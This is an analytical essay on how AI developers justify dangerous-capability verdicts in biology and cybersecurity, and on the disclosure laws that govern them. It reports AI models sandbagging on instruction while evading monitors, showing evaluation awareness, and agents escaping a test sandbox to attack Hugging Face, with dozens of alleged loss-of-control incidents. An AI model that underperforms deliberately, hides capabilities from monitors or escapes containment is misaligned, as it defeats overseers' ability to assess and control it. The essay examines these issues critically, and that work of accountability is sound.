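|---|---|---|---|
| Troubleshooting in virology | 31% | 55.78% | 63.11% |
| Errors in published protocols | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% |
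| Errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.44% | 63.46% |

OpenAI concluded that it should treat Astra as High because three results were above the thresholds. This is much clearer than a bare verdict, but every threshold in the table is still a choice. The 36.4% comes from 12 experts, so it depends on the scores of two or three people. It's also unclear why a novice should become dangerous once the model outscores a good expert on a written test. And OpenAI gives no rule for combining the tests. Three out of four results above the threshold were enough for High, and none out of four meant "not Critical", but readers can't tell what one or two would have meant.

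OpenAI wrote that setting a threshold was difficult for three of the four Critical tests. It relied on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and expects to change the thresholds as it learns more. Some scores were far enough below the threshold that a somewhat lower one would not have changed the result. On a test of predicting which coronaviruses can enter which animals' cells, Astra's best score was 0.45, and the threshold was 0.75. On the AAV test, however, both Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, would have exceeded a threshold of 0.5.

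Putting a number in the policy doesn't remove the need for judgement either. Anthropic's threshold for AI research refers to a doubling of the pace of progress, and people still dispute whether the company has reached it.

### The biology verdicts

OpenAI has been attaching numbers to its thresholds. Anthropic's February 2026 policy instead puts less emphasis on using thresholds to rule a danger in or out, and more on an overall assessment of risk, according to hugobowne's summary of the Mythos Preview card. Anthropic's higher biology threshold, CB-2, covers a model that could functionally replace rare expert talent in work on new weapons.

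Anthropic judged Mythos Preview below CB-2 mainly because of its weaknesses. *CB Threat Models*, a page of the same summary, lists a tendency to over-engineer and difficulty telling workable plans from unworkable ones. It also reports a more definite result from an uplift trial, in which no participant produced a plan that expert graders considered both highly uplifted by the model and credibly executable. One such plan would have removed an important reason for the verdict, so this result comes close to showing what would have changed it.

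Later verdicts rely more on earlier ones. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 was below CB-2 but said this was much less clear than for previous models. It also thought the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers without safeguards. In July, Anthropic judged that Opus 5 was also below CB-2 and that its risk in this area was no higher than Mythos 5's. The comparison is valid, but any doubt about Mythos 5 also applies to Opus 5.

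For Opus 5.5, Anthropic pointed to weaknesses that remained from Mythos 5.1, which doesn't tell readers at what level the verdict would change. For Mythos 5.2, it relied on its expert exercise, in which no feasibility score exceeded 3 out of 10. Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 is below CB-2, but asks what score would have crossed the threshold. Readers don't know whether a 5 would have been enough or whether it would have taken several reports with an 8.

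OpenAI rated both GPT-6.2 models High in biology, the same level as GPT-6 Astra. According to Mowshowitz, the models scored slightly lower on the tests for High and made a little progress on the tests for Critical. He thinks they are probably below Critical but isn't confident of it. *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), by SecureBio, a non-profit that studies catastrophic biological risks, gives OpenAI's verdict some support. It found mixed changes from earlier models and no "distinct step change" in biological capabilities.

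Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels, which it describes as levels at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm if nobody takes measures against it. It also has lower alert thresholds. ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, a record of Google's February 2026 document, notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the alert threshold for cybersecurity but not the critical level. An alert threshold gives outsiders earlier notice than a critical level alone would, though it's more useful if they know how far apart the two are. The 14-page model card for Gemini 4 Argon doesn't specify the launch thresholds, so readers can't tell what red-teaming result would have stopped the release.

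### The cybersecurity verdicts

In cybersecurity, OpenAI and Anthropic reached different verdicts on their latest models. OpenAI put GPT-6 Astra and both GPT-6.2 models at Critical, its highest level. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 was below Tier 2, the upper threshold in its policy.

A model is at OpenAI's Critical level if, without human help, it can either find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a broad goal. Anthropic's Tier 2 instead requires a combination of abilities, including adapting to stay inside a system. A model that could build excellent attacks but couldn't remain undetected in a network might therefore reach Critical but not Tier 2.

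OpenAI's main evidence for Astra came from tests on real software. The company's experts gave the model the source code of a widely used browser and told it to break into the browser. They supervised it for safety but could not offer ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had an attack that worked on a version of the browser without some of the usual protections. Adapting the attack to the official release took another 12 hours. In a separate test, Astra broke through the protections of an operating-system kernel within 12 hours.

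Results from Irregular, a security company, were less clear. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, up from 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But it solved none of the seven hardest, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI's threshold refers to "many" hardened systems, while the card describes success against one browser and one operating system, so OpenAI had to decide whether two successes were enough. It probably had little reason to overstate the evidence, because a Critical verdict meant more safeguards and limits on who could use the model's full cyber abilities.

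Readers can't tell from the published scores why the two companies reached different verdicts. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, and Mowshowitz reports that Mythos 5.2 has essentially saturated it too, so the benchmark doesn't distinguish the two models. Both companies also use CyScenarioBench, which tests long, multi-step attacks, but Anthropic's product page *Claude Mythos 5.2* notes that each developer's scores are from different tasks. To find out whether the verdicts differ because of the models or the thresholds, an outside evaluator would have to give both models the same tasks and apply both companies' threshold definitions to the results.

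### "We cannot rule it out"

OpenAI first commented publicly on Astra's level on 7 August 2026, when it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra was at Critical. It had reached this conclusion the previous night, after several days of strong test results. It paused internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements, and began monitoring all of the model's agentic use for risky actions. The system card of 3 September was more definite and put Astra at Critical.

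A precautionary verdict, "we cannot rule it out," requires much less proof than the alternatives. A developer has to defend all four premises to place a model below a threshold, and has to show that the model provides the dangerous ability to place it firmly above. The precautionary verdict requires only serious doubt about one of the premises. This is especially useful in biology, where direct proof that a model can help someone make a weapon would require a dangerous experiment. Anthropic used the same reasoning in 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards because it couldn't rule out that the model gave the level of help described in its policy at the time.

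However, readers learn little from a precautionary verdict about how dangerous the model is. OpenAI's "precautionarily" High verdict for Astra is consistent with the model giving novices a great deal of practical help or none at all. OpenAI acknowledges that further laboratory studies may change the verdict. But once a company has the safeguards in place, it can easily repeat the verdict for the next model, and it has less reason to pay for a study that would settle the question.

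Another question is how much doubt should lead to a precautionary verdict. Anthropic applied one to Opus 4 but decided that Mythos 5 was below CB-2, even though it considered that judgement much less clear than earlier ones. The decision may have been correct, but a policy could make such decisions easier to check by stating a probability. For example, a company could commit to applying the safeguards if it thinks there is at least a 10% chance that the model has reached the threshold. The estimate would still be a judgement, but readers could see how cautious the company intended to be.

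### Stein-Perlman's critique

In June 2025, Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the website AI Lab Watch, published *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*. He argued that developers reported strong results and then declared their models safe without explaining the connection.

His clearest example is OpenAI's o3. The company wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, and so had not yet reached High. Yet o3 matched or clearly beat human experts on three of its four biology tests and did so well on the fourth that OpenAI considered it nearly saturated. Stein-Perlman thought these results suggested a dangerous ability and certainly didn't rule one out. He made the same complaint about hacking. OpenAI's Deep Research, a tool for long research tasks, solved 70% of a set of professional-level challenges, but OpenAI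 maintained that it couldn't succeed at them "sufficiently" and never specified what would be sufficient.

He found similar gaps at the other companies. Google DeepMind judged Gemini 2.5 Pro safe in biology but published only six multiple-choice results, with no human scores for comparison. Anthropic stressed that Claude Sonnet 4 was less capable than Opus 4. This was weak evidence of safety, since Anthropic believed Opus 4 might be dangerous.

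Stein-Perlman's other main objection was that the companies tested their models badly. On part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.24 and the earlier 3.6 Sonnet scored 0.21 when Anthropic tested them. METR had already got 0.51 from 3.6 Sonnet on the same tasks. The difference between testers was therefore ten times the difference between models. Meta concluded from low scores that its models were far from being a cybersecurity threat. When other researchers let the model reason in writing and use tools, its score on one set of tasks rose from 5% to 100%. Stein-Perlman accepted that Meta's model wasn't dangerous, but the tests hadn't shown this.

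Anthropic had partly answered the RE-Bench point in its card, explaining that its scores weren't directly comparable with METR's because the infrastructure differed. This is a fair reason not to read too much into the exact gap, but it doesn't show that Anthropic had tested the model at full strength, which a safety verdict requires. Stein-Perlman also wanted developers to give models several attempts, because real users often can. He noted that when Google DeepMind recalculated one AI research score this way, it rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72. At least one person at Anthropic disagreed with him about whether several attempts were appropriate for SWE-bench Verified.

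Some of the later cards are much better on these points. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI published a threshold next to each biology result, adjusted for refusals, and ran the design tests on a version of the model trained not to refuse. It also combined several attempts on some hacking benchmarks. On a test of figuring out how a program works without its source code, Astra solved 99.2% of the tasks within four attempts. But the main objection still applies to Anthropic. Mowshowitz's question about Mythos 5.2 is the same one Stein-Perlman had asked 17 months earlier.

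### A laboratory trial with novices

Stein-Perlman inferred from o3's scores that the model might well help a novice. OpenAI thought it could not quite do so yet. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) is relevant to this disagreement because it measured what novices achieved in a real laboratory.

From June to August 2025, the researchers had 153 novices attempt a series of laboratory tasks modelled on the steps for producing a virus. They randomly assigned each person to a group that could use language models or to one that had only the internet. They registered their plan in advance, and the investigators didn't know which group a participant was in. The primary outcome was whether someone completed the whole workflow. About four people (5.2%) did in the group with language models, compared with about five (6.6%) in the internet group.

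With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. A rough 95% interval for the difference runs from about 9 percentage points worse with a model to about 6 points better, and a 6-point gain would nearly double the success rate. The group with models did better on four of the five individual tasks. The largest difference was in cell culture, where 68.8% succeeded with a model and 55.3% without. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in an analysis they added after the trial, and estimated that a model made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval was 0.74 to 2.62, which includes both a modest disadvantage and a very large benefit.

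The trial suggests that high scores on written troubleshooting tests overstate how much a model helps a novice in the lab. Models of that generation could match experts on these tests, but few people who used them completed the workflow. A novice may not know what to ask, may describe a problem badly, or may lack the manual skill to follow good advice. OpenAI's verdict on o3 was therefore probably more reasonable than the model's scores suggested, though Stein-Perlman was right that the company hadn't explained the verdict.

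The trial also used models released by the middle of 2025, more than a year before GPT-6 Astra and Mythos 5.2. Newer models may be better at noticing what a novice has misunderstood. The trial provides little evidence about CB-2 or OpenAI's Critical threshold, which concern help for experts. A stronger trial would use a current model and either enough participants to detect a doubling of the success rate or easier tasks that more people can finish.

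### When a model recognises the test or holds back

To conclude from a low score that a model lacks a capability is to assume that the model did as well as it could. A person who fails an exam on purpose can get the same score as one who doesn't know the answers, and the same may be true of a model.

Evaluation awareness gives a model the information it would need to hold back on a test, though it doesn't by itself mean that the model does so. Testers often look for remarks in the model's written reasoning that a task looks like a test, but this misses cases where the model recognises the test without mentioning it. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic's finding that the model could often distinguish tests from real use even when it didn't mention this. He agrees with the company that this wasn't yet distorting the results much, and predicts that later models will get better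 at telling the difference while mentioning it less. OpenAI has since reported that GPT-6.2 Astra shows more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra did.

OpenAI also studied deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging. It instructed GPT-6 Astra to do worse than it could on tests of dangerous knowledge and of programming, and the model did. When OpenAI also told the model to hide this, the company's monitors mostly failed to detect it. OpenAI concluded that it would probably be unable to reliably catch covert sandbagging by the model. Because the model was following instructions, these experiments show that it can hide its ability but not that it does so without being told to.

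Researchers at Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to use AI models safely even if they are untrustworthy, have raised similar doubts. They question how reassuring good results on behaviour tests can be when the model may have recognised the tests.

Evaluation awareness and sandbagging affect only some verdicts. They don't cast doubt on OpenAI's decision to put Astra at Critical in cybersecurity, because a model can't fake a working attack on a browser. But OpenAI's decision that Astra is below Critical in biology depends on low scores, as does Anthropic's view that Mythos 5.2 lacks the judgement of a rare expert. A model could score low or give bad advice on purpose. Mowshowitz mentions possible sandbagging in his comments on GPT-6.2's biology results, although he says this comes more from a general concern than from the scores.

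Low scores can also have several ordinary causes. On the retired protein-binding test, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.6%, while GPT-6 Astra and a version of it trained not to refuse both scored 0.0%. Refusals are therefore an unlikely explanation, but Astra may have used a worse strategy. To narrow down the cause, testers could train the model further on similar problems with known answers and see whether its score jumps. They could also compare its score with its scores on harmless tasks of similar difficulty. A large, unexplained gap wouldn't prove that the model was holding back, but it would be a good reason not to base a verdict on the low score.

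## What is withheld from the public and what the law requires

To check a developer's verdict properly, a reader would need the test questions, the model's answers and whatever else the company knew when it decided. No developer publishes all of this, and some of it should stay private. Companies have several reasons for withholding information, but a good reason to withhold one part of a test often doesn't apply to the rest. For example, a company can publish the score even if the questions are too dangerous to publish.

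### Size, computing power and data

Developers usually cite competition when they withhold a model's size, training data or computing power, as with GPT-4's design. xAI made this argument in a December 2025 lawsuit challenging a California law that requires AI developers to reveal their training data. The company argued that its datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). It also pointed to court orders in cases involving OpenAI and Perplexity that let only the lawyers see training data, as PPC Land's *xAI sues California over law forcing AI firms to reveal training secrets* reports.

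This is a good argument for keeping the datasets and the training method secret, but a weak one for hiding the total computation used in training. A rival who learns that a model took 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train can work out roughly what it cost, but not how to build it. Also, California's main law on frontier models covers only those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so a company that accepts that the law applies to its model has already revealed that it used more than that.

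Knowing a model's size adds little to an assessment of what it can do, because tests measure ability directly. The training data matter more, because a contamination check requires them. But a developer could let a reviewer search the data on the company's own computers and publish only the share of test questions found there. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) discuss technical tools for this kind of access in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, but they think the tools must become more efficient before companies can rely on them at scale.

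### Test questions

Developers keep test questions private because published questions tend to end up in training data. This is a good reason to withhold the questions, but not to withhold how many there were, who wrote them or how the answers were marked. Once a developer retires a test, it no longer has this reason and can publish the questions unless they are hazardous.

But when the questions are secret, outsiders can't tell whether the developer used the same ones for each model or quietly dropped some. A hash function, which turns any file into a short string of characters called a hash, partly solves this. Before the first test, the developer puts the questions in a file and publishes the file's hash. Changing even a comma in the file would produce a different hash, and nobody can work out the questions from the hash. When the developer later publishes the file, anyone can recompute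 the hash and confirm that the questions haven't changed.

OpenAI could have used the same method to prove that it made its GPT-4 forecasts before it had the results. For a secret as short as a single number, the developer would have to add a long random string before hashing. Otherwise, an outsider could hash every plausible number until one matched.

### Hazardous details

A test question about a failed step in growing a virus may teach readers something dangerous, and the correct answer is more dangerous. But most of the information readers need to interpret a test result is harmless. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reporting standard for chemical and biological benchmarks, developed with the help of 23 experts. Its checklist includes the number of questions, the scoring method, the graders, the human baseline and the uncertainty of the score.

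Suppose a developer tests whether a model can find the mistake in a procedure for growing a dangerous virus. With invented figures, it could report the test like this:

| | Published | Kept private |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 120 short-answer questions | The questions |
| Grader | Two virologists, who didn't know which answers were the model's and agreed on 93% of them | The marking guide |
| Baseline | 20 virologists with internet access, who averaged 41%; the best four scored above 52% | Their answers |
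| Model | The final version, with further training to stop it refusing | Any hazardous prompts |
| Score | 58% with one attempt per question; 95% margin of about 9 points | The model's answers |

This table shows that the model did clearly better than a typical virologist, but not which procedure failed or how to fix it. OpenAI already reports some of its tests in nearly this way, including the one on errors in unpublished protocols.

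Even a bare score could attract people who want to misuse a model, by advertising which one is best at virology. McCaslin and colleagues accept that publishing details can create such "attention hazards", though developers already promote their models' scientific abilities, and OpenAI announces when a model is at High in biology. A score for each step in making a weapon would be riskier, because it would show an attacker where the model helps most. A developer could publish the total score and give the breakdown only to reviewers.

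The danger of disclosing a software flaw usually lessens with time, because attackers can use the flaw only until the software's maker fixes it and users install the fix. OpenAI could say how many hours Astra took to break into a browser without describing the flaw, and it can publish a full account once the fix is in place.

### Safeguards

Developers also withhold details of their safeguards, because an attacker who knows what a filter looks for can reword a request to avoid it. Charnock and colleagues warn that even outside evaluators could learn ways around the filters that would help attackers if leaked.

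This justifies keeping the filter's design secret, and perhaps delaying news of a serious weakness until the company has fixed it. It is a poor reason to withhold how often testers get past the safeguard. If a developer reported that skilled testers had succeeded in three of 40 attempts of ten hours each, an attacker would learn only that each success takes about 130 hours of work on average. The figure would be much more useful to customers and regulators, who want to know how strong the safeguard is and whether the next version is better. Google withheld the success rate of hidden-instruction attacks on Gemini 4 Argon.

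### Internal models and unreported tests

Developers publish a system card when they release a model, so the public usually gets none for a model that only the developer's staff use. Publishing results for such a model could show rivals what is coming, and an unfinished model changes so often that its scores soon go out of date.

A model can do harm before its release. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the agents ran on experimental versions of OpenAI's models, with the safeguards of the public versions left out or removed. Tests of the released version could easily miss this danger.

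Competition is a good reason to keep an internal model's design and launch date secret, but a company can still announce that the model may have reached a threshold. OpenAI announced this about GPT-6 Astra on 7 August, almost four weeks before the release.

Leaving out tests that the developer ran on a released model is the hardest omission to justify. Some omitted tests are faulty or redundant, but readers can't tell these from tests with inconvenient results. If a model exceeds the threshold on four of 12 hacking tests and the company publishes only the other eight, the model looks much safer than it is, even though every published score is correct. McCaslin and colleagues describe a related problem in which companies report results only for a version with safeguards, which makes the model seem less dangerous than it would be if someone bypassed them. As a warning, they cite the drug company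 Merck, which obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years.

A developer could list every evaluation it ran, with a line explaining each missing result. Publishing the list before testing would be better, because the developer couldn't choose which tests to mention after seeing the scores.

### Who sees what the public doesn't

Developers share some of the information they withhold from the public with regulators, government institutes or vetted reviewers. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that a developer that leaves hazardous details out of its report give them to an independent third party and include that party's statement in the report. In the invented virus example, a government institute could read all 120 questions and confirm that they test what the company claims.

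A regulator receives what the law requires companies to file, and often has the power to demand more. An institute such as the UK AI Security Institute has no such power, but developers agree to let it test models before release. Private reviewers such as METR and SecureBio also work under agreements, which may limit what they can publish.

Charnock and colleagues distinguish three kinds of model access. With black-box access, an evaluator can send requests and read the answers, sometimes along with the model's written reasoning. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities the model gives to possible next words. With white-box access, the evaluator can examine the model's internal workings in full and train it further. More access makes the evaluator less likely to miss a dangerous ability, but it also exposes more secrets. Next-word probabilities alone can help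 an outsider work out a model's size.

Companies can reduce the risk of leaks with non-disclosure agreements, temporary accounts and rooms where reviewers read documents on site. Other industries already do this, and Charnock and colleagues think such measures would probably make wider access to AI models safe enough. In practice, evaluators have mostly had black-box access, often for only a few days. The UK institute and Apollo Research, another external evaluator, had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5.

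The public benefits from a reviewer's private access only if the reviewer can report what it found. A statement that an institute "reviewed the evaluation" is worth little if the institute could not have published a disagreement. Anthropic redacted some of METR's findings, which shows that a developer may also control parts of a reviewer's report.

### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text. The law covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting those used in later training. It puts most of the duties on "large" developers, which together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

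Every developer the law covers must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The deadline matters because some system cards have come late or not at all. The report must give the model's release date, the languages and types of output it supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on them. It must also give the developer's website and a way to contact the developer.

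A large developer must add summaries of the following:

- its assessments of catastrophic risk from the model
- the results of those assessments
- how far outside evaluators were involved
- the other steps it took under its safety policy

A system card that contains all this meets the requirement. "Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a weapon of mass destruction, a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human supervision, or a model evading control.

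The law doesn't require benchmark scores or any other numerical test results. A company could plausibly comply by writing that it had tested the model's knowledge of biological weapons and found it below the company's threshold. Anthropic's and OpenAI's recent cards already contain far more than this legal minimum.

Large developers must also publish their safety policy and follow it. If they change it materially, they have 30 days to publish the new version and a justification.

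Developers may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. These grounds cover most of the reasons for secrecy discussed above. Developers must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the original text for five years. But the duty to explain applies only to redactions. Since the law requires only summaries, a company can leave out a score or a minor test without redacting anything, and so without having to explain the omission.

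Developers send other information to the state privately. A large developer must give California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it sets. Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours to a suitable authority if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The public can't obtain these documents through a records request. From 2027, the office will publish an annual report of anonymised, combined information about the incidents.

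Under the law, a developer may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless it acts in good faith and the statement is reasonable at the time. The law also protects employees responsible for assessing or managing these risks when they report a serious danger or a violation to the authorities, which gives the state another way to learn what a company has withheld.

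A large developer that breaks the rules on publishing, reporting or following its own policy faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The maximum for one violation is about 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with revenue just over $500 million, and a far smaller share for the largest developers. Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty, not members of the public, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026).

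### The EU Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act has applied to new general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. According to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), developers of these models must write technical documentation, tell companies that build on the models about their abilities and limits, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. If a model could pose risks on a very large scale, its developer must also evaluate and red-team it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

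The Act leaves much of the detail to a Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote and the EU published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but companies that follow the code can use it to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral have signed it.

Under the code's chapter on safety and security, a developer sends a Safety and Security Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The report must contain much more than California requires. It must include all evaluation results relevant to the large-scale risks and explain how the developer ran and scored the tests, how it elicited the model's abilities, and, where the comparison makes sense, how the model compared with people. The developer must also supply at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and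 more if the AI Office asks.

Choosing transcripts at random avoids the selection bias of hand-picking them, but five are too few to estimate a rate. If a model makes a serious mistake in 20% of cases, five random samples have about a one-in-three chance of including none (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

The public is entitled to much less. The code requires the developer to publish a summary only if, and only as far as, it is necessary for assessing or reducing the large-scale risks. The summary only has to describe the results and safeguards at a high level, and the developer may remove anything that would weaken the safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. The developer doesn't have to publish a summary for a model that counts as similarly safe to an earlier one, or safer. The developer is the first to judge whether a summary is necessary, and readers who haven't seen the full report are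 in a poor position to dispute that judgement.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed it in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it close to California's law. Large developers must publish their safety policies and report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

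| | Public | Private | Are scores required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Safety policy and transparency report | Risk assessments for internal use, incident reports | No |
| EU Code of Practice | Summary of the Model Report, under certain conditions | Full Model Report, safety policy, incident reports | Yes in the full report, but not in the summary |
| New York, RAISE Act | Safety policy | Incident reports | No |

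Illinois' SB 315 adds audits from 2028, in which an outsider compares the statements a company is required to publish with the evidence. An auditor could find a hacking test that the company left out of its system card, which readers of the card can't do. How much the audits help the public will depend on what the auditors examine and how much of their findings becomes public.

### Private disclosure in place of public disclosure

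Laws and voluntary agreements may be encouraging companies to tell officials more and the public less. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) warns that both increasingly focus on disclosing information "behind closed doors", which the group thinks can't create the same trust and accountability as public disclosure. Partnership on AI reviewed more than 150 documents to see what 13 organisations had published about the effects of their models. It found more information than ever about how people use AI and how it may affect jobs, but little about how often harms and serious incidents occur.

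Its review covered what happens after release, so it is only indirect evidence about capability evaluations. The review also doesn't show that companies publish less because they file more. SB 53 created a new duty to publish. The concern that filing will reduce publication fits the EU Code better, because the evidence most useful for checking a verdict goes to the AI Office and the public may get only a summary.

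Private filing has a clear advantage for hazardous material, and a company may tell a regulator things it would never publish. But outsiders have often found errors that an official might well have missed. Martínez could question GPT-4's bar exam percentile only because OpenAI had published it. A regulator who has to read hundreds of pages for each new model can't replace everyone who might look closely at one number. It would help if developers published a list of what they had filed privately, even without the contents.

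### Enforcement up to December 2026

The first public accusation under SB 53 came about six weeks after the law took effect and concerned a verdict based on judgement. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety policy when it released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. This was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. According to the Midas Project, the policy therefore required special safeguards against misaligned behaviour, such as deception or sabotage, and OpenAI didn't appear to have them.

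OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work independently for long periods. It called the policy's wording ambiguous and said it had clarified the meaning in the system card. It concluded from indirect tests and its own experts' opinions that the model lacked this autonomy, but admitted it had no definitive way to measure autonomy. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI couldn't prove this and should have clarified its policy before the release.

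The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating, and no ruling or penalty had become public by December. To prove a violation, the state would probably have to show that OpenAI misread its own policy or that its evidence about autonomy was too weak. Either would be difficult to prove because the policy leaves so much to judgement.

Other companies' policies have the same problem. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored 12 of them on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. Many policies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important decisions, which makes it hard to tell whether a company has kept its promises. Stelling and colleagues note that it remains legally unclear what would violate SB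 53. Because the law holds companies to policies they write themselves, it also gives them a reason to keep the wording vague.

The Hugging Face attack revealed a gap in the law's reporting rules. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that OpenAI didn't have to tell the state about it. The law counts an incident as critical mainly if it causes death, injury or catastrophic damage. A model deceiving its developer can also count, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. A break-in that injured nobody can therefore fall outside the definition, even if it is strong evidence of a dangerous ability. OpenAI did notify the EU under the AI Act, according to a headline linked in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.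 Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that the company has since asked the state to strengthen SB 53, including by making developers monitor models for such behaviour during training and testing.

California sued OpenAI over its testing on 16 November 2026. The two claims rest on older laws against unfair competition and public nuisance, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The state is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, court orders, and the return of any profits from the alleged misconduct. No court has yet ruled on the case.

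Part of the suit concerns withheld information. The complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of all the incidents. The California Attorney General claims that the company responded to subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI disputes that it has been secretive. A spokesperson told the Associated Press that the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to deal with the problem and had published technical and independent reports (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). If the state is right, even a subpoena may not get withheld evidence to a regulator quickly.

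The European Commission gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026 and used it within weeks. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August.

Reports also differ on what the Commission asked. Arab48 says the replies from more than 30 companies were about safety and security. Mondaq's more detailed account says the Commission asked those companies about copyright and training data because they hadn't published the required summaries. It says separate requests covered safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. If Mondaq is right, the figure of 30 doesn't show how many developers had to answer questions about dangerous abilities.

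A request doesn't mean a company has broken the law, but a misleading or incomplete answer can lead to a fine. If the answers aren't sufficient, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself. In mid-October, the Commission was still reviewing the replies, and no fine had become public by early December. The Commission hasn't named the companies, so readers of a new system card can't tell whether the AI Office has questioned the evidence behind it.

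## Outside evaluators and the dispute over Anthropic's pace of research

External evaluators usually publish at least their conclusions, while a regulator may keep what it learns private. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on automated research and wrote that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, which a company is unlikely to write about its own report. METR thought the survey of 16 employees provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because the sample was small and the questions were coarse. It also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI would greatly speed up research long before it could do all of it.

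On 5 November, METR published an estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had until October 2025, a pace close to a threshold in the company's policy. METR had seen far more internal data than evaluators usually do, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so other outsiders can't properly check the estimate.

### The terms an evaluator works under

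An evaluator's findings apply to the model it tested. ARC never tested the final version of GPT-4, for example, and a test of a public model reveals little about a stronger one that only the developer's staff use. Limited time also restricts what an evaluator can learn. METR had ten business days and five tasks for Opus 5.5, which may be enough to notice a large jump in ability but not to find out what caused it.

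Evaluators cannot test every claim by prompting a model. To find out whether a company's research has sped up, they need internal records, and the developer chooses which ones to provide. Anthropic's February report relied heavily on unpublished evidence, including the company's own research tests and its monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR had seen some of this evidence through other work with Anthropic, but it did not assess whether the company was right to leave it out of the report.

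METR states on its *Featured Research* page that it accepts no compensation for risk assessments, and donations pay for its work, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. The companies give it model access and free tokens, which it also uses for its own research and engineering. This is a smaller conflict of interest than a fee, but an evaluator that needs a developer's permission for future access still has a reason to avoid displeasing it.

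Readers can allow for such limits if they know about them. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) proposes that every report on an AI evaluation state who the evaluators were, what they tested, how they tested it, what access and resources they had, how they were chosen and paid, and whether anyone independent reviewed the work. It also proposes that evaluators justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations.

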